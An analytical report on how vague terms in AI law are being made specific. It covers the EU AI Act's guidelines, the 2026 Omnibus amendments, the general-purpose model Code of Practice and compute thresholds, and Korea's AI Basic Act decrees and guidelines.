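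The Commission's guidelines are useful largely because of their examples. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In one example, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but this ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. A reader could have guessed the first answer from the text of the Act, but the second is less obvious because the employee and the customer are on the same call.

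Two days later the Commission published guidelines on the definition of an "AI system", which determines whether the Act applies. The definition depends on whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs, a test that nearly any statistical software could meet if read broadly. The Commission excluded basic data processing, simple predictions such as forecasting from a past average, and some uses of linear and logistic regression. Lenders have scored applicants with logistic regression for decades, and credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, so the guidelines left it unclear whether the Act covers one of the most common cases.

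The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidance on which systems are high-risk, with practical examples. FoxxeLabs' *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time* reported that the Commission missed that date and then postponed the guidelines again. By mid-June it had released a draft, which Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes as covering classification thresholds, the role of human oversight and systems made of several connected parts. Under the original timetable, firms' duties would have started less than seven weeks after mid-June.

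Providers need this guidance because the Act lets them exempt themselves. A system in a listed field, such as hiring, is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". Software that converts CVs into a common format probably qualifies for the exemption, while software that ranks applicants does not. A tool that converts CVs and also highlights "relevant experience" is a less clear case, and its provider is the first to decide whether it is exempt.

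The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a list that includes at least eight more planned sets of guidelines, on subjects such as responsibilities along the supply chain, the overlap with data protection law, and "substantial modification". The guidelines on substantial modification will help to decide when an updated system has to meet the high-risk duties.

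### The Omnibus on AI

By late 2025 it was clear that neither the standards nor the guidance would be ready for August 2026. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and both institutions approved it in June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

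FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act High-Risk Rules Timeline Fractures* explains that the Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and guidance. Even without these, the duties would have started by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed uses and by 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Legislators made these latest dates the fixed starting dates. Firms now know when the duties start, whereas under the Commission's version they could have started sooner if the standards and guidance had been ready. Neither version allowed late standards to delay the duties past these dates, so if the standards slip again, only another amendment can move the dates.

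The other changes to dates are smaller. Member states have an extra year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, where firms test AI under supervision. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text and were already on the market before 2 August 2026 had four more months, until 2 December, to start marking the output as artificial.

Legislators also clarified which existing systems are exempt from the high-risk duties. If a provider has put one unit of a system on the market before the duties begin, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. So a firm could sell one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and 10,000 identical copies in 2029 without meeting the duties for any of them. Only systems meant for public authorities have a fixed deadline to comply, 2 August 2030. The amended text is more definite than the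 old one, but it rewards firms for launching early and leaving the design unchanged, even if a redesign would make the system safer. The practical effect depends on the coming guidelines on modification, since few AI products go years without an update.

Several changes narrow the scope of the high-risk rules. Besides the new definition of "safety component" and the transfer of machinery, legislators decided that a wireless device no longer counts as high-risk merely because it needs outside testing for radio interference, if the interference does not affect health or safety.

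A broader power concerns products such as medical devices and toys, whose safety laws may overlap with the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to adopt, by 2 August 2027, delegated acts that limit specific AI Act duties wherever the other law protects people at least as well. The duties in Article 15 are among those it may limit. The Commission may not reduce the overall level of protection, but someone will have to judge whether a medical device rule on performance is "equivalent" to an AI Act duty whose content is still unsettled.

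One of the clearest improvements to the Act's duties concerns firms that turn someone else's AI into a high-risk system. The original supplier already had to cooperate with these firms, and must now also give them sufficient documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing where relevant. A supplier can avoid these duties by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

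Legislators also extended the permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. It used to cover only providers of high-risk systems and now also covers providers and deployers of other AI. This eases part of the conflict with the GDPR's near-ban on processing such data. The Commission wanted a looser test, but Cooley notes that legislators restored the condition that the processing be strictly necessary. They also refused to drop the duty to register systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk category, but reduced the information providers must supply.

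One change left the duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale vaguer than it would have been. The Act had let the Commission impose a standard template for providers' monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced the mandatory template with guidance and a voluntary one, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can design monitoring to suit their own systems.

The new prohibitions, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Legislators added them to the Commission's proposal during negotiations that overlapped with the Grok episode of January 2026. They defined some terms closely. For example, the ban on non-consensual images covers realistic depictions but not cartoons, and it does not cover an editing tool that only changes the background of an existing intimate picture. But for systems not intended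 for such images, much depends on whether the provider's safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". According to the preamble, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. That test can keep up with new techniques, but what counts as the state of the art will have to be argued each time.

| Change | Kind | Does it refine the law? |
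|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Date | No, though it gives others time to do so |
| Exemption for each existing type and model | Date and scope | Clearer, but a poor fit for safety |
| "Safety component" and radio products | Scope | Yes |
| Machinery, and duties that overlap with other product laws | Scope | Depends on the Commission's delegated acts |
| Suppliers' cooperation with firms that adapt their AI | Duty | Yes |
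| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Duty | Yes, and it widens a permission |
| Staff understanding of AI | Duty | Mostly a weakening |
| Monitoring template becomes voluntary | Duty | No |
| Sexual images without consent, and child abuse material | Prohibition | Yes, with a new vague term |

Four of these nine changes clearly refine the Act: one refines its scope, two refine duties and one adds prohibitions. None of them specifies what "appropriate" means in Article 15. The legislators left that to the standards bodies, and also asked them to write further standards covering both the AI Act and other product laws. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these should spare firms from following two separate sets of standards. Writing them will add to the work of the standards bodies, which are already late.

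### The argument over delay

Legislators favored postponing the duties because they concluded that keeping the original date was not worth the expense, and because they worried that countries would apply the rules differently. Standards are voluntary, so the Act allowed providers to comply without them. But each provider would have had to write its own interpretation of Article 15, then perhaps rebuild its system when the official one arrived. Several countries also had no authority ready to answer questions.

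*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025. Most participants supported the Act's aims, but the companies complained of vague definitions, trouble deciding whether their systems were high-risk, and uncertainty about who in a supply chain is responsible for what. Some described an atmosphere of fear.

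The study's most useful finding on lock-in is that, while waiting for the rules to become specific, some firms complied only vaguely, others calculated that they could afford not to comply, and others avoided products likely to count as high-risk. Some of these habits could outlast the uncertainty that caused them. A firm that has arranged its products to stay out of the high-risk category has a reason to defend the category's current boundaries. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study, but the researchers also interviewed civil society groups, and the "simplification" the researchers argue for means clarifying the law and removing overlaps without lowering protection.

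The study proposed postponing some deadlines, clarifying suppliers' duties, and leaving more to sector-specific laws. The Omnibus contains a version of each. The study also called for performance-based technical requirements where the present ones are rigid or redundant, which would directly affect Article 15, but legislators did not adopt that proposal.

The civil society groups in the study defended the Act more strongly than the companies did and warned that reopening it could weaken it. They were particularly concerned about biometric surveillance. Their fears were partly justified. Legislators rejected the two proposals that would most clearly have reduced scrutiny, on registration and on sensitive data, but the delay leaves some people without protection for 16 months and others for longer. For example, the Act will protect an applicant wrongly rejected in 2029 by a hiring tool that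 came on the market in January 2028, but may not protect one rejected by an identical tool released two months earlier.

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, objects to delay for a different reason. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, written for The Regulatory Review before the Omnibus passed, he argues that a pause exposes flaws in a law's design without correcting them. He thinks the main flaw is the Act's claim to be "future-proof", which he says the late addition of rules for general-purpose models had already disproved. He expects technology to overtake the Act's design again, and he thinks the Act can't be repaired quickly enough because nobody continuously monitors its effects, delegated acts take time and attract political disputes, and the Commission controls when a revision begins.

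He would build revision into the law. Firms would report machine-readable data, and legislators would have to revise the Act once the number of incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a set threshold. This would help because an option to revise has no value if nobody uses it. Choosing the threshold would be difficult, though. Reported incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because firms have become better at reporting, and only the first is a good reason to tighten the rules.

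The Omnibus passed in about eight months and repaired several definitions, so the Act was less rigid than Schrepel feared. Parliament and the governments also showed that once the Commission has reopened a law, they can add matters it did not propose. But legislators moved quickly because almost everybody wanted to avoid a deadline, and they added no trigger of the kind he suggested, so the next revision will again depend on a Commission proposal.

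The pause also delays the experience that any revision would rely on. Until December 2027, authorities will have no high-risk duties to enforce, and courts will have no penalties for breaching them to review. The main rulings on the GDPR's broad terms came, on average, a little over six years after it began to apply. At that pace, the Court of Justice would explain what "appropriate" accuracy means in about 2034.

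## How are the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models being made specific?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before the first high-risk duties take effect. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice until a technical standard exists, so the duties did not have to wait for one. The Commission's first draft of the Act had no chapter on such models, so these rules were a late addition.

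### From uses to models

In April 2021 the Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would have faced strict duties, while a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). One general-purpose model can power both products, and its developer may not know what customers will build with it.

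In a consultation in August 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI and employs Uuk, warned that the draft had no provision for models that cut across its high-risk categories. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, raised the idea of treating such models separately in November 2021, and France developed it in 2022. Late that year, around the time ChatGPT appeared, the governments agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. Parliament proposed tiered rules for foundation models in June 2023. That December, negotiators settled on basic duties for all providers, with lighter ones for open-source models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

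Uuk concludes that ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore" and that the EU's institutions adapted the law as the technology changed. He helped shape the rules he is defending, but the dates support his account of the order of events. They are weaker evidence that the Act can adapt now that it is in force, because legislators were still rewriting a draft at the time.

An opposing view is that legislators added a new layer to a product safety law. Much of the Act, like other EU product law, places duties on whoever puts something on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* follows the same logic by excluding models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, Defossez and Napier (2026) argue that the Act sorts AI into fixed risk classes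 although AI systems keep changing, so a system that becomes more dangerous after deployment may stay in its old class. They expect that legislators will have to keep amending the Act in reaction to events.

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects to the Act's categories. AI researchers hardly used the term "general-purpose AI" before the Act, and she thinks fixing such terms early could commit Europe to an outdated framework that is hard to revise. She also argues that the Act treats systemic risk mainly as a technical property of a model, although the harm depends on who deploys the model and who oversees the deployers. This is a reasonable criticism of the Act's definition, but it applies less to the Code of Practice, which lists the number of users, the level of human oversight and how a developer releases a model among the sources of risk.

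Uuk and his opponents can both be right, because legislators adapted the draft by adding a chapter on models but left the existing use-based structure in place.

### Articles 51 to 56

| Article | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Classifies some models as carrying systemic risk | What counts as "high impact capabilities" |
| 52 | Makes providers notify the Commission of such models, and lets them argue that a model over the threshold does not belong in the category | How strong the argument must be |
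| 53 | Requires all providers to document their models, inform firms that build on them, respect copyright and summarise their training content | How much detail is "sufficiently detailed" |
| 54 | Requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there | Little |
| 55 | Adds four duties for models with systemic risk | How much risk is acceptable |
| 56 | Provides for codes of practice | When a code is adequate |

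A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models, be significant for the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. For example, a flaw in a model could spread this way if thousands of products relied on it.

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also include a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

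Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the articles as amended in July 2026, lists the four duties in Article 55. A provider must evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer cannot tell from these phrases when it has done enough to comply.

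Developers who follow neither a code of practice nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. The Omnibus on AI removed the Commission's power to approve codes. The Commission must now assess whether the codes cover developers' duties and publish the result. But Article 55 still refers to "an approved code of practice", although there is no longer a procedure for approving these codes.

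### What the Code adds to "assess and mitigate"

The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks takes up a single clause of the Act. Independent experts, whom the Commission appointed, turned it into a procedure. Nearly a thousand organisations and individuals took part in the drafting, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late and amid speculation about industry lobbying. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, together with a statement from the people who led the drafting. It contains ten commitments. A developer about to release a model works through the main ones roughly as follows:

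1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democratic processes.
2. It analyses each risk by writing scenarios, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
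3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, by criteria that it has set out in a written framework.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the analysis. It may not proceed until the risks are acceptable.

The Code also sets many deadlines. A developer must finalize its framework at least two weeks before release. Within five business days of finalizing it, the developer must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must reassess the framework at least every 12 months. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated risk report every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is about to replace the old one.

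| Duty in Article 55 | What the Code made concrete | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Full assessment before release, outside evaluators unless an exception applies, and at least five random samples from each relevant test | Which tests are "state of the art" |
| Assess and mitigate risk | Four compulsory risks and the steps above | What level of risk is acceptable |
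| Report incidents "without undue delay" | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Whether its model led to the harm |
| "Adequate" cybersecurity | A minimum attacker to defend against, and a list of measures | Which other attackers to plan for, and substitutes for listed measures |

Incident reporting changed most. A developer now has two days to report that its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects a causal link.

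The security commitment is nearly as specific. Developers must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. The exemption therefore widens without an amendment each time a developer releases a stronger model for download.

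### What the developer still decides

The Code specifies how a developer must judge risk but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. For each compulsory risk, the developer must define measurable "tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. The developer then explains why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. Risk estimates can be ratings such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

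Suppose two developers build equally capable models. One sets its unacceptable tier for cyberattacks at a model that can break into a well-defended bank with no human help. The other sets it at a model that halves the time a skilled team needs for the same attack. If both models can halve the time but cannot attack alone, only the second developer's tier requires it to add safeguards before release. Both tiers are measurable, but the Code sets no common threshold for comparing them.

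CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise notes that providers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must set their risk tiers in advance. This stops them from changing the tiers after seeing their test results, though they may revise their frameworks later if they record the changes and the reasons. A template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains sample wording for an unacceptable cyberattack tier, but adds that the Code does not prescribe it and developers may change it. Earlier drafts of the Code went further by including key performance indicators. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, dropped them and announced that the final text would have none.

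Large developers already worked this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code's rule on acceptable risk with the developers' own safety policies, including OpenAI's from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May 2025, which both predate the final Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares the third draft with companies' voluntary commitments. Building on existing practice made the Code easier to accept and gave its drafters methods that had already been tried. It also risks lock-in, because a method that companies designed for themselves is now the standard way to comply with the law.

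The Code's glossary adds to this risk by defining "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to manage the risks. However, it defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, and the Code requires providers' frameworks and tests to be state of the art. A provider that lags behind the research can therefore fall short even if its competitors lag too. This lets the law incorporate better methods, but someone has to establish what the state of the art is before the AI Office can enforce it.

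The developer makes the first judgement, as firms do under the GDPR's balancing test. The AI Office is better placed than most data protection authorities to check that judgement, because it receives the developer's reasoning at about the time of release, without having to wait for a complaint. The developer's judgement still applies until the AI Office challenges it.

### Who the rules cover

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, address who has to comply with the Act, which the Code does not settle. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, audio, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for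 systemic risk. The guidelines also cover who counts as the provider and when the open-source exemption applies.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final guidelines with the version the Commission put out for consultation a few months earlier. The Commission changed its position on several points, and the law firm expects further changes as the technology develops. A number in guidelines is easy to correct because the Commission can replace it on its own. For the same reason, developers can't rely on it as they could on a number in the Act, and a court may disagree with it.

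### Who signed, and whether the Code has changed

The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories to the Code of Practice in early 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said it would show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Meta refused to sign. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. Companies that do not sign are still bound by the Act. Meta, for example, must meet Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU, but it has to work out its own method and persuade the Commission that the method is adequate.

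The safety chapter had not changed by August 2026, 13 months after publication. Its drafters had asked the Commission to publish, along with the Code, a procedure for reviewing it about every two years and making emergency updates in rare cases. That schedule would put the first review in mid-2027. The Code is less outdated than its age suggests, because a year before the 2026 incidents that led the Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic, its drafters had already included loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks that signatories must assess.

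Most of the recent refinement is interpretation. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a session on 17 July 2026 about model safety and managing systemic risk.

In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, one of the code's ten commitments. Under it, a developer must define who inside the company oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who checks that it is adequate. The report interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret statutes, by the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It then compares the result with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers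 a checklist.

The part of Commitment 8 that the report found most in need of clarification is already among the most detailed passages in the Code. It even gives an example of an arrangement that counts as compliance, with a board committee for oversight and a chief risk officer who does not also run research or product development. If this passage needs clarifying, the shorter ones probably will too. The Act requires developers to mitigate risk, the Code describes a process for doing so, and the report explains that process. The Code and the report are quick to write and revise, but neither binds a court.

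### The 10^25 threshold

The compute threshold is a precise rule in a vaguely worded law. It is set at 10^25 operations, which a machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach. Developers can estimate a model's total before training begins, so they know early whether the law will presume that it has "high impact capabilities". They can't be as certain that it will actually have those capabilities, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

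The number of models above the compute threshold has grown quickly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put it at around 20 in early 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives about 30 publicly available models in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. If the number grows at a constant percentage rate from 30 to 165, it will be roughly 65 in December 2026. According to the paper, its forecasts do not translate directly into the number of models the Act covers.

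The lead drafters of the safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. One provider may have several models, so the two sets of figures do not conflict yet. But the drafters warned in July 2025 that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models. They recommended raising it, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, considering measures other than compute, and stating publicly that enforcement would focus on risks specific to the frontier.

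The threshold has become dated because it is fixed while the compute used to train frontier systems keeps growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that this compute doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in 20 months. If the threshold had risen in step with the largest training runs since the Act entered into force in August 2024, it would now be about 25 times as high, at 2.5 × 10^26. Raising it once would not help for long. In April 2025, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered two models instead of 30, but the median forecast is that 81 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, about half the number forecast to exceed the current threshold.

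The threshold can also miss capable models, because developers can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Defossez and Napier argue that a rigid number gives companies a reason to stay just below it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) found that the threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025, and because training compute is still growing, it probably covers nearly all of them now. The threshold is therefore still a fair way to identify models that might be at the frontier, but it has become a poor way to tell which ones are, since many models above it must by now be well behind the best.

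The duties are lighter than they look for a model that is above the systemic-risk threshold but behind the frontier. The Code requires less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for example by waiving the six-monthly reports. A model released before the Code was published can be a reference model if its developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This spares developers some pointless work, but it also allows a model that was never assessed under the Code to serve as the safety benchmark for later ones.

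The Commission can correct the threshold in Article 51 more easily than Congress could have corrected the 180-day rule for stored emails in the United States. The article requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. According to the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, a delegated act takes effect unless one of them objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

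Yet in late July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10^25. Legislators did not change it in the Omnibus on AI either. Raising the number would not require any company to rebuild anything, so this is not lock-in in the usual sense. One possible reason for the delay is that any increase would release some developers from their duties, which is awkward for a regulator that has only just begun to enforce them. The wording also makes delay easy, because the number is exact but the duty to update it depends on the vague term "necessary".

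### Enforcement since August 2026

Nobody could enforce the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models for its first year, until the Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand information and safeguards, and fine a company for refusing to answer. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

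The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, who represents providers before the AI Office and had found it very cooperative until then, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. If the AI Office disputes any answers, its decisions could give the first official view of what "assess and mitigate" requires in a real case. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters of the safety chapter had called for a year earlier.

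The Omnibus on AI extended the AI Office's role from models to some of the products built on them. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. So it supervises a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, while national authorities supervise a hiring tool that another firm builds on the same model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A single regulator can now follow a risk from a model into its developer's own products.

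Staffing limits how much of this the AI Office can do. Uuk reports that by July 2026 the office employed more than 125 people and was expected to grow to a little over 140. The drafters of the safety chapter had wanted 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to risks.

The most demanding duties also depend on what developers report about themselves. The compute threshold for these duties is exact, but the AI Office compares it with a figure that comes from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that no regulator has an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers declare. In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell,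 asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' reports, including figures for compute and test results, in a letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

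## How is Korea's AI Basic Act being filled in?

Korea's government can add binding detail to the AI Basic Act by decree, so the Act is a test of whether decrees make vague terms precise sooner than courts do. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present voting in favour. The Act merged 19 bills and won support from both main parties despite the turmoil over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law (Choi 2025, *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*). It took effect on 22 January 2026.

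Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, found little in the Act about how far its duties go or which firms in the supply chain owe them, but thinks the decree and guidelines have since clarified much of this. The detail came late, however. According to Lee, the Ministry of Science and ICT planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but did so on 8 September. A 40-day consultation on a revised draft began on 12 November and ended about a month before firms had to comply.

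### Three sets of duties

| Track | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 31) | Generative AI and high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that a service uses AI, and label what generative AI produces |
| Safety (Article 32) | Very large and advanced systems | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and monitor the system |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | Systems that could significantly affect people in the listed fields | Check the system's status, plan for risks, explain results, provide human oversight, keep records |

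One system can fall under more than one track. For example, a medical chatbot built on a very large model could be subject to all three sets of duties. According to Lee, firms with high-impact AI must also post their risk plans, user protection measures and a contact person on their websites.

### From Article 2 to the guidelines

Bank software that scores loan applicants must meet two conditions to count as high-impact. It must be used in one of the ten fields listed in Article 2, which in CSET's translation include judgements with a "significant impact" on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions. It must also be capable of significantly affecting life, safety or fundamental rights. The drafters used the same vague idea to describe both the field and the system.

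The decree did not make the idea much more precise. Lee explains that it leaves the decision to the ministry, which considers how widely people use a system, how severe and frequent the risks to fundamental rights are, and the particulars of the use. Two careful officials could weigh these factors differently. Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's vagueness would probably leave gaps.

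The government could also have used the decree to add fields to the list. Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, notes that the draft added none and infers that the ministry wanted to keep the Act's reach at the legal minimum. That is plausible, but nobody yet had any experience to show which fields were missing.

Ministerial notices are meant to add the next level of detail. The ministry announced a draft notice on the duties of high-impact operators in March 2026. It had not issued the notice by 29 October, according to the Busan Ilbo newspaper report *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026). In December, employers were still complaining that the notice was not final.

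Most of the detail is therefore in the guidelines, which are not binding. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry has published guidelines on identifying high-impact AI, the duties of its operators, assessing its impact, labelling generated content and keeping advanced AI safe. A firm that follows them is fairly safe from action by the ministry, which both wrote them and enforces the Act. The firm has less protection if a customer sues and a court reads "significant impact" more broadly than the guidelines do.

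Firms must check whether their AI is high-impact before they offer it, but lawyers still find cases that the layers of rules leave open. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports on a seminar in Seoul on 16 November at which Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described several. The Act names loan assessment and hiring, but it is unclear whether setting insurance premiums, automated share trading and other personnel decisions also count as high-impact. Having a human make the final decision does little to settle the question, because someone must still work out how far the AI's score influenced that person. EU courts face the same problem in deciding whether lenders "draw strongly" on a credit score.

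Kang also described firms that plan to create their own "medium-risk" group, with some safeguards, for services they are unsure how to classify. This protects customers in the meantime, but firms will differ on what belongs in the group.

### Who "provides" the AI

The Act places duties on businesses that develop and provide AI, or that use somebody else's AI to provide a product or service. Kang's most serious example is a bank that builds its own scoring software and uses it in-house to assess loan applicants. The bank could argue that it is neither kind of business, since it does not provide its AI to others or use somebody else's, and so need not tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang did not claim that this reading is correct, but argued that the Act should rule it out because applicants who do not know about the AI can hardly challenge its result.

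Businesses want the same wording clarified for a different reason. The Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business lobby, asked the ministry in October to treat in-house AI separately from commercial services unless it is high-impact, and to count tools shared among a group's affiliates as in-house. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's guide for companies, 이 (2026) already argues that a firm does not come under the Act just because its staff use AI to summarise documents.

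A clause that exempted ordinary office tools but covered high-impact ones would largely satisfy both Kang and the federation. Publishing more examples of "significant impact" would not let the ministry resolve the doubt about which event triggers the duties.

### The 10^26 threshold

The decree's safety track covers systems trained with at least 10^26 operations in total, ten times the EU's figure. 파이낸셜뉴스's *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026), a Korean news report, gives two more conditions: the system must use state-of-the-art technology and threaten grave harm to fundamental rights. Digital Today adds that a system must meet all of the conditions.

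Korea's safety duties apply only to models that pass a training-compute threshold and also meet two vague conditions. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is therefore exempt however dangerous it is, and one trained with 2 × 10^26 may be exempt too. The EU's threshold instead creates a presumption that a model is covered, and the Commission can add smaller models.

Some models meet the compute condition, since two publicly available ones were already above 10^26 operations in April 2025. It is unclear whether any model meets all three conditions, because the ministry does not appear to have publicly applied the other two to a named system. Min predicted in 2025 that very few models would ever meet the criteria. This looks wrong for compute, given the forecast growth in the number of models above 10^26 operations, but it could still prove right for the three conditions together if officials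 read the other two strictly.

Even developers that know they are covered must wait for the ministry's notice on how to fulfil the safety duties. The ministry announced a draft in July 2026 but had not issued the notice by the end of October.

파이낸셜뉴스 compares Korea's approach with a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that developers stop for outside evaluation each time AI reaches a certain level of capability. Both attach extra duties to the most advanced systems. But Korea's duties start at a set amount of compute, which is a poor measure of a model that improves through better methods, and developers assess their own systems.

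### What firms ask, and the dispute over watermarks

The ministry's help desk for companies had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, a report in the technology newspaper Electronic Times. Of these, 212 (46%) were about transparency and 117 (25%) were about whether a system was high-impact. Transparency probably leads because it affects anyone who puts a chatbot or image generator in a product, while most firms don't work on high-impact uses such as power stations or loan decisions. The figures don't show how many firms are confused, because companies that have never heard of the Act don't contact the help desk.

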